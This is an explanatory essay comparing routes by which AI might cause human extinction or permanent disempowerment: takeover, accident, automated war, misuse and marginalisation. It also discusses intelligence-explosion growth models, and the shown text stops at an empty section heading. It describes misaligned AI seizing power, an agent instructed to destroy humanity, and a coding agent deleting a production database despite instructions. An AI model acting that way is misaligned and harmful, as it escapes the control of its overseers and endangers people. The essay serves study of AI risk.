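# Would Rapid Gains in AI Capability End Humanity? Extinction, Takeover, Accident and Marginalisation Compared

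## The question, the argument and the terms

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects in some other way. For decades, mathematicians and philosophers discussed it as a question about machines that nobody knew how to build. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the discussion has centred on language models, the technology behind such chatbots, because they have improved quickly and their makers now let them take actions as well as answer questions. People who disagree about the risk often have different outcomes in mind, so clear definitions are especially important here.

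### Language models and agents

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Given "the kettle began to", it might put a high probability on "boil", a lower one on "whistle" and almost none on "resign". These probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each simple processing unit in the network affects the units after it. At the start, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, a computer runs the model on a piece of real text, compares its probabilities with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this billions of times.

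Developers do this in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they may train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward can depend on human raters' preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check that the answer is right. Many recent gains have come from training models to write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer, and from letting them work in this way for longer.

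Nobody in this process writes down what the finished model will do in a given situation. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares AI engineers to a biologist with a printout of someone's DNA, who may know what certain genes do but could not predict how the person will behave. According to the summary, engineers know even less about how a model's weights relate to its behaviour.

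An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and choosing its own actions. Software known as scaffolding turns a model that only produces text into an agent. The scaffolding gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file store or a command line. The model writes an action, and the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. The underlying model may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, where a mistake only produces wrong text, but an agent can act on the mistake before anyone has seen it.

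The strongest AI models of late 2026 are very capable but very uneven. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He produced it with Claude, Anthropic's model, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, and counts it among hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes and three working electronic devices designed from scratch. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum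 ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 began with an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. OpenAI's own figures, relayed in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), are also mixed. The company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but the success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

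Lists of what AI cannot do have become outdated. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that most experts thought AI could not complete projects lasting several days on its own or solve mathematical problems that need novel insight. By November, models had done both.

### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

The worry is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

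The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for rapid gains in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now means a period in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that each gain in capability makes the next come sooner. Although the paper is now treated as a founding text in the literature on extinction, Good opened it by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

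Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made that condition the main problem in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. As the Oxford Martin School (2014) put it when announcing the book, the fate of many animal species depends more on people than on the animals, and humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way, except that humanity gets to make the first move. Much of the argument depends on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Bostrom imagined an agent that is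 told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so.

Twelve years later a model helped to prove that hypothesis, and the disaster in Bostrom's story did not follow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives two readings of the event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, called the proof the warning sign that people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI. The other reading is that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Both readings are about capability, but Bostrom's story was also about what a system with an open-ended goal would do once it could seize resources. A proof made by a mathematician working with a model is hardly evidence either way about that.

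The worry reached a much wider public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. The statement gives no mechanism, date or probability, which is presumably why such a mixed group could sign it.

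Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) made a far more specific claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die, and they insist that they mean this literally. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president. According to a review in Lawfare, their phrase "grown, not crafted" names a core source of the danger, which is that engineers who do not know how a system works cannot be sure what it will pursue. The claim is conditional, and they call the default outcome lethal but preventable, since no such system exists yet.

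### What "the end of humanity" can mean

These warnings describe more than one kind of event. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that no humans would be left. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, concludes with existential catastrophe, which it describes as "the extinction of human civilization". People could survive that.

Extinction is the death of every human being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Even a surviving group that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and concluding that it will die out requires further assumptions about biology and the remaining technology. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) defines near-extinction as a drastic reduction of the human population over thousands of years.

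Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but permanently destroys their capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. A long collapse is not necessarily irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that societies might stay reduced for centuries and still recover, and recovery need not bring back today's institutions. Anyone who predicts irreversible collapse therefore has to explain why the survivors could never reorganise, which is harder than explaining why civilisation would collapse.

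Disempowerment is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its own future, however it happens and whether or not people survive. It is permanent when there is no realistic way to regain that influence. Permanent disempowerment does not require a disaster, and it could happen to a rich and healthy population. Handing decisions to machines is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still challenge those decisions and take the authority back.

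Existential catastrophe means extinction or any other event or process that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, including permanent disempowerment. Global disruption can occur without collapse, and collapse can occur without extinction. These outcomes can also overlap, so adding their probabilities can overstate the total risk. In a hypothetical example that leaves collapse aside, someone who gives extinction a 5% probability and permanent disempowerment 20% must put existential catastrophe between 20% and 25%, depending on how much the two overlap.

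The hardest line to draw is between kinds of disempowerment. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish a loss of autonomy, in which AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or direct their own destiny, from a mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They count the first as a failure to survive, together with extinction and near-extinction, but not the second. They also note that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability. Sienicki and Sienicki would classify some of the same futures differently. Under their definition, people who lived pleasantly under kind machines that governed for ever would still be permanently disempowered, because they would have lost their influence over the course of civilisation with no way to regain it. Two people could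 therefore agree on every fact about such a future and still report different probabilities of doom.

Takeover and marginalisation are both routes to disempowerment. In a takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power, against their makers' intentions. Marginalisation is disempowerment that happens because human work and judgment are no longer needed, without any seizure of power.

### The argument in four steps

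The case for extinction by takeover can be laid out as follows.

1. Gains in AI capability will be rapid, and will produce systems far more able than people.
2. Some of these systems will act against people.
3. Systems that act against people could win.
4. Winning would mean killing everyone.

The argument assumes that rapid gains would bring AI systems to a dangerous level before people have learned to control them. Good's explosion would do this, but the argument does not require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues describe a world of "supernumerosity", in which millions of AI systems of roughly human ability run large parts of the economy and the weapons. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think that even systems on the level of a moderate human genius would outcompete people, because such systems could copy themselves almost at once, think faster and work without breaks.

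Those who expect some AI systems to act against people usually start from how training works. Developers reward behaviour but cannot install an aim directly, so the resulting system may be misaligned, meaning that its goals or behaviour conflict with what its developers intended. A misaligned system need not be hostile to harm people. AI Frontiers illustrates this in its summary of the book, noting that most people bear orangutans no ill will but destroy their habitat anyway because they want the land.

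Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to argue that such systems could win. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat a human opponent, even without being able to predict its moves. But in chess both players start with the same pieces, and only skill decides the result. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish ability from influence. In their view, a system may excel at mathematics or software and still have little effect beyond the setting in which people use it, unless it also has access, permissions and time.

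An AI takeover would not necessarily lead to human extinction, though the word "takeover" can suggest that it would. People live all over the world, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and adapt, so a process that could wreck the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill everyone. An AI system that had taken over would need a reason to kill everyone, or would have to be so indifferent to people that they died from the side effects of its actions.

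Cappelen and colleagues reduce all this to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They describe four ways humanity might survive. A scientific barrier may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If neither happens, the systems' goals may keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that have destructive goals. The longer version of the argument separates two cases that the third way treats as one. A system with such goals may never act against people, or it may seize power and then let people live, which would be a takeover without extinction.

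A person can reject any one of the four steps and accept the rest. An engineer might expect rapid gains and some misaligned systems but trust people to catch them in time. A philosopher might accept that a takeover would happen but doubt that the winners would bother to kill anyone, in which case the outcome could still be an existential catastrophe. The probability of the conclusion is the probability of the first step, multiplied by that of each later step given the ones before it. If each of these probabilities were 80%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the conclusion would have a probability of about 41%. Evidence for one step also does not carry over to the others. The Riemann proof is evidence of how able the systems are, but not of whether their victory would lead to extinction.

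Several other bad outcomes do not depend on every step of the argument. An accident can come from a system that was, as far as anyone could tell, doing what its makers asked. In war and misuse, the hostile intention is human, and the AI system may work exactly as its user wishes. Marginalisation requires AI to become good enough to replace human work and judgment. This could happen slowly, and it requires no conflict, victory or deaths. Someone who finds the idea of hostile machines absurd has a reason to dismiss the four-step argument, but would need other reasons to dismiss these outcomes.

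## How intent, speed and permanence separate the outcomes

A takeover, an accident, a war and a slow loss of influence could all end in human extinction, or in a population with no say over its own future. Researchers mostly distinguish these outcomes by asking whether anyone meant to do harm, whether the damage came suddenly, and whether people could recover from it. Each question can mean at least two different things, and some disagreements about the risk come from people answering different versions.

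### Intent

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies omnicides, events in which all or almost all people are killed. Its decision tree first separates unintentional omnicides from those that resulted from an intent to kill. It then divides the intentional ones by whether the intent was held by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself.

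Every omnicide fits at least one of these five classes, but some fit several. For example, a government might order an attack that a company carries out using AI systems with murderous aims of their own. To make the classes exclusive, Critch and Tsimerman put each event in the first class it fits, in the order unintentional, state, institutional, individual and AI. This attack would therefore count as omnicide by a state.

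Because AI comes last, its class contains only events in which no human meant to kill. This matters for agents that people deliberately set loose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody built from OpenAI's GPT-4 a month after its release and told to "destroy humanity". It looked up nuclear weapons, posted some tweets and got no further. If a far more capable version had succeeded, Critch and Tsimerman's rule would attribute the deaths to an individual, however independently the agent had acted.

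Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if it results from an intent to kill, even if the killers did not intend to kill everyone. They borrow the doctrine of transferred intent from criminal law. If a murderer's attack on one person also kills a crowd, the law treats all the deaths as murder, not manslaughter. In one of their stories, a robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal pathogen and plans to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most people die. The omnicide still counts as intentional, although the company wanted safety for its staff and did not plan to kill everyone.

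The line between intentional and unintentional extinction is less clear when the killer is indifferent. In Critch and Tsimerman's example of unintentional omnicide, robots gain legal rights, take over the economy and politics, and cover farmland with solar panels until people starve. In their example of omnicide by AI, the ruling systems harvest living things, including people, as fuel and building material. Human deaths are not the machines' goal in either example. The distinction seems to be whether the machines use people's bodies as a means or let people die as a side effect. A superintelligence that destroyed humanity's habitat much as people destroy the orangutan's would therefore seem to belong in the unintentional class, along with economic processes in which no system rebelled. So the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict could be classified either way under the tree's first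 question.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) presents an earlier tree that sorts harms to society by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. One of its classes, wilful indifference, covers human creators who pursue profit or influence and accept widespread harm as a side effect. The 2025 tree has no such class, so a company that foresaw mass death and carried on anyway would have to be classed as causing it either deliberately or by accident.

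Hendrycks and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI Safety, ask where the danger comes from. They name four causes:

- Malicious use, in which people deliberately do harm with AI. They call this cause intentional.
- An AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them. They call it environmental or structural.
- Organisational risks, such as leaks and a weak safety culture. They call these accidental, and compare them to Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle.
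- Rogue AI, meaning the difficulty of controlling systems more intelligent than people. They call this cause internal to the technology.

Of these causes, the race is the hardest to classify with a yes-or-no question about intent. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who expect a 99% chance of losing a war if they hold back from automation, and who accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid it. These leaders knowingly risk extinction without intending it. The numbers are invented, but even if automation otherwise guaranteed victory, the gamble would make sense only to someone who thought extinction less than about ten times as bad as defeat. Leaders who see defeat as the end of everything they care about might well think so.

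One event can have several of these causes. In an example from the same paper, a race leads a company to save money on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. Hendrycks and colleagues give no rule for choosing a single cause, and they hardly need one, because they want to know where people could intervene. In this example, people could intervene at three points or more.

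### Speed

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws the standard distinction between the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, superintelligence could cause abrupt, large-scale events that lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

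The decisive hypothesis starts with one superintelligence whose influence reaches every important system and grows unchecked. For example, the more computing power it acquires, the better it becomes at acquiring more. The accumulative hypothesis starts with many AI systems that each do local damage. The damage spreads through particular groups of institutions, and the problems make one another worse. Society may partly recover, but each disruption leaves it less able to correct the next.

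Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Public distrust caused by earlier deepfakes and disinformation hampers efforts to restore order. Governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy world, so the story doesn't show how a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile one, as the hypothesis requires. It is more convincing about how earlier damage could prevent recovery than about how small harms could add up to a catastrophe.

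Kasirzadeh illustrates the decisive view by quoting the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Ord argues from the meaning of the term, saying that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history", the point at which humanity failed. But a slow decline can also pass a point after which recovery is impossible, and that point could fit Ord's definition even if the causes had built up for a century and nobody noticed when it passed. His definition therefore does not rule out the accumulative path. Kasirzadeh notes that Ord himself contrasts the sudden threat of nuclear weapons with the gradual threat of climate change.

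How fast a failure seems also depends on which part of it is timed. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour as trading algorithms reacted to one another. Almost $1 trillion in market value disappeared along the way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the crash as a small-scale example of decisive failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives it as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the market took years to become dependent on automated trading. Both descriptions are accurate. A long build-up gives people more time to prevent a collapse, even if the collapse itself is too fast to stop once it starts.

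Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and simulations to find the thresholds, which are so far unknown. The second is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Tighter connections explain how a collapse could spread but not why it would last, and the world's economies did recover from the pandemic.

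### Permanence

A disaster, however terrible, is recoverable rather than existential if survivors would still have a realistic way to rebuild a viable civilisation and regain influence over its course.

The number of deaths in a catastrophe is not enough to establish whether humanity would recover. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and their examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. Chin uses a much lower threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Neither threshold marks the point at which recovery becomes impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures if only one of them permanently destroyed knowledge and the ability to cooperate.

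They also separate permanence from pessimism. A low estimated chance of recovery is not yet an irreversible loss. To keep the two apart, they divide the probability of an existential outcome into branches. Let p be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let Q be the probability that humanity, given that catastrophe, avoids every existential outcome. The catastrophe branch is then

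p × (1 − Q).

If, for illustration, p were 10% and Q were 90%, this branch would contribute 1%. The total also includes a second branch for existential outcomes without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of influence. People who estimate existential risk by imagining disasters and asking who would survive them implicitly set this second branch to zero.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves tentatively argues that a loss of humanity's potential, properly understood, is equivalent to a loss of expected value, which is the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On this view, an event that cut the chance of recovery from near certainty to one in a thousand could be an existential catastrophe even if the survivors later recovered. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, however, a civilisation that recovered would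 never have suffered an irreversible collapse.

The phrase "loss of control" is similarly ambiguous. The "Loss of Control Playbook" (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two prominent definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 International AI Safety Report requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database, despite explicit instructions to change nothing, arguably met the European definition. It did not meet the report's definition, because people easily regained control.

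Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps with great sacrifice. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, based on a threshold the US government used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

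A review of how researchers use the term "loss of control" covered 130 works and found 40 scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to put a dollar figure on the damage. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none of the 12 was a mere deviation, and four ended in extinction.

Stix and colleagues place each scenario on two scales. Severity means how many people it affects and how badly, and persistence means how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which is different from whether the damage is permanent. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which does not include standing the fallen ones up again. A pathogen might die out within months but leave irreparable damage, while a computer virus might circulate for decades and do only damage that can be repaired. The chart cannot show such differences, because both scales use the same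 estimate of economic damage. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, and that economic damage may not be the ideal measure. The degrees are useful for deciding how serious an incident is, but they are a poor guide to whether humanity could recover from it.

### Three hard cases

The first case is an automated war that continues after it stops serving its commanders' aims. In a story by Hendrycks and colleagues, rival armies give AI systems more and more control over retaliation because none of them trusts the others to hold back. One system falsely detects an attack and strikes, the other side's systems strike back, and the war is over before anyone knows how it began. In a similar story by Critch and Tsimerman, leaders program red lines into fleets of drones, which keep fighting while the populations they defend die out.

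Hendrycks and colleagues classify their war under the AI race, while Critch and Tsimerman classify theirs under intentional omnicide by states. Chin's nearest category, geopolitical risk, is unintentional. The commanders did intend to kill enemies in certain circumstances, but they never wanted this war, and by the end they may be dead or desperate to stop it. Transferred intent fits well enough if somebody ordered the first strike, but less well if a false alarm triggered a standing order to retaliate. The race is the more useful description for anyone trying to prevent such a war, because the inability of the leaders in the story to trust one another is a bigger problem than their wish to kill. They would have preferred a world in which every country automated less.

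The war is also both slow and fast, since handing over control takes years and the escalation may take minutes. Whether it is existential depends on who survives and what they can rebuild, which is unclear in both stories.

The next case is a comfortable population that can no longer change its government. Critch and Tsimerman's tree does not apply, because nobody has killed anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues might trace the situation to malicious use, if a dictator used AI to take permanent control, or to an AI race, if competition led people to hand over decisions one by one. The change could have happened overnight or over a century. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends only on whether it is permanent. That is the hardest thing to observe, because even after fifty years a permanent government may look exactly like one that will fall within a year.

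We can examine whether people still have the usual ways to regain control. Hendrycks and colleagues note that dictatorships have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the dictator's death, and that AI systems, being hard to "kill", could provide a continuity that no human ruler can. Formal rights are weaker evidence that people can regain control, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe, people could keep their formal authority after losing any effective influence. A population might go on voting long after votes had stopped changing anything.

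The last case is a system that kills while doing exactly what it was told. Suppose a terrorist asks a model for a deadlier virus and gets one. Suppose a factory owner asks for as many paperclips as possible, and a superintelligence turns everyone into paperclips, as in Bostrom's well-known thought experiment. Or suppose thousands of companies tell their systems to cut costs, every system does so, and people end up without jobs or food. Grey and Segerie classify the virus as misuse, the paperclips as misalignment, and the cost-cutting as a systemic risk, which comes from the way many systems interact with society.

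We therefore learn very little from whether the system obeyed. We also need to know what people wanted when they gave the order, and whether we are judging the system by its user's intentions or its developer's. The terrorist's model did what its user wanted, but if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests, it was also misaligned with its developer's intentions.

### The scenarios side by side

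The table applies these distinctions to the main scenarios. Each entry describes a typical version, and most scenarios have variants that would be classified differently.

| Scenario | Who means to kill? | How fast? | When is it existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | The AI, or nobody if deaths are a side effect | Usually sudden | If everyone dies, or people can never regain power |
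| Accident at an AI developer or user | Nobody | Sudden, often after years of weak safety practice | If nobody survives, or survivors can never rebuild |
| Automated war | Commanders, though they do not mean to kill everyone | Years of delegation, then rapid escalation | As for an accident |
| Misuse, such as an engineered pandemic | A state, institution, group or individual | Sudden | As for an accident |
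| Human regime that AI makes permanent | Perhaps nobody, since the rulers want power | Sudden or gradual | If no vote, revolt or succession could ever end it |
| Accumulating social harms | Nobody needs to | Gradual, then a triggering event | If society can never rebuild |
| Marginalisation | Nobody | Gradual, perhaps with no triggering event | If people can never regain influence |

Accumulating harms and marginalisation are easy to confuse because both are slow. Marginalisation need not end in collapse, however, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis does. Chin groups the two together as gradual loss of control. Chin defines this category by a critical event that triggers a catastrophe, but illustrates it with a scenario in which AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy.

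Researchers also disagree about what counts as a cause. Hendrycks and colleagues count races and organisational accidents among their four causes, while Grey and Segerie treat them as amplifiers that make misuse, misalignment and systemic risks more likely and more severe. The label matters mainly if someone adds up the risks from each category, because the total would count a catastrophe twice if a race led a company to release a rogue system.

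The most important disagreement is about which outcomes to include. Sienicki and Sienicki give permanent disempowerment the same standing as extinction. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out because of its uncertain nature. Their method would also have had difficulty measuring it, since a prosperous but powerless population might show no economic damage. Critch and Tsimerman include only killing, which excludes disempowerment. They acknowledge that this also excludes one form of extinction, since a population that stopped having children could die out within about a century without anyone being killed.

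## Whether capability gains would be fast, and why speed matters

The argument for extinction by takeover begins with rapid gains in AI capability. People use "rapid" to mean at least three things, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

### Fast, accelerating and explosive progress

Progress can be fast without accelerating. If a measure of capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and eightfold again in the next. Progress accelerates when each doubling takes less time than the last. A company might achieve this by hiring ever more researchers or buying ever more chips, but the acceleration would end when the company ran out of money.

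In an intelligence explosion, faster AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Some of the equations do predict this, though it sounds absurd as a forecast. The paper calls a weaker possibility "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed.

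The weaker possibility is the one that matters for human survival. If ten years of AI progress happened in one year, it would make little difference to the people living through it whether the growth curve was heading for infinity.

### A model of the feedback loop

The usual model comes from the economics of growth. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, which economists usually measure as efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. The term dA/dt is how fast A improves, and E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers.

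The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. Two teams may try the same idea or wait for each other's results, so doubling the number of researchers usually makes progress less than twice as fast. If λ were 0.7, progress would be about 62% faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team that used to improve the software by 10% a month will manage only 5% a month once the software is twice as good.

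With human researchers, E grows slowly, and the percentage growth of A fades unless companies keep hiring. With full automation, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, growth accelerates, because the extra research effort from each improvement more than makes up for the harder problems that remain. If λ is less than β, growth slows down even with full automation.

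The table gives the time in months for later doublings under three values of λ, assuming β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Third doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.3 | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| First ten doublings together | 26 | 45 | 91 |
| All doublings together | 35 | No limit | No limit |

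When λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. These times form a geometric series that sums to about 35 months, so in the equation A passes every finite value within that time. When λ is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before.

A λ of 1.2 is consistent with the point that duplication should keep λ at 1 or below, because the 1.2 stands for the ratio of λ to β, which can exceed 1 even if λ does not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that the level of technology, A, has no natural units. Setting β to 1 therefore amounts to choosing a scale for A.

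Estimates of the ratio are close enough to 1 to leave the question open. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of historical data from three subfields of AI research that gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if the ratio stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

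Tadepalli is less sure, partly because the simple model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given stock of chips yields on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly, because greater efficiency helps little if people still have to do the critical tasks, and even systems that can do every task have to share a fixed number of chips. Capability seems to be improving fast enough, with an estimated return of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which don't account for any shortage of chips for training and experiments.

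Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop can sustain itself only if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since the launch of coding agents, though this figure has been rising. So the loop was probably not self-sustaining as of September 2026. This is compatible with the estimates from Chan and colleagues, which apply to a world where AI already does all the research.

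### Why growth would not become infinite

Hardly anyone expects software to become infinitely good after 35 months. The usual view is that the equation would hold for a while and then fail as progress neared some limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes the more basic objection that the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain went straight back into research. An improvement helps only after a person or system has designed it, built it and put it to work. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

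If every generation takes at least a week, for example, only a finite number of generations can fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite at every date, however large the gains are. For A to become infinite in finite time, the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite, and the gains must add up without limit.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Automated researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they take one year to double it again, then six months, then three, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Generation times that shrink in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... do not meet the first condition, because that series has no finite sum. Ord shows that A would then not become infinite in finite time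 even if every trip multiplied it by 2^A. If the times shrink only slightly faster, it can, even with smaller gains on every trip.

This matters well before infinity. With a λ of 1.2, the fourth doubling takes just under three months, about as long as a large training run can take today, and the fiftieth takes less than four hours. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffolding, are very short, but Ord expects their benefits to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

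Ord's result is only mildly reassuring, because growth can still be faster than any exponential when the generation time is fixed. He thinks it is plausible that growth would start at the steady pace of human research, accelerate as automation shortens the generation time, settle into a much faster steady pace once that time can get no shorter, and finally level off. It could level off at the limits of neural networks or of the available training data, far below the best intelligence physically possible. The danger would depend on how capable the systems are at that point, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

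### Compute, data and human work

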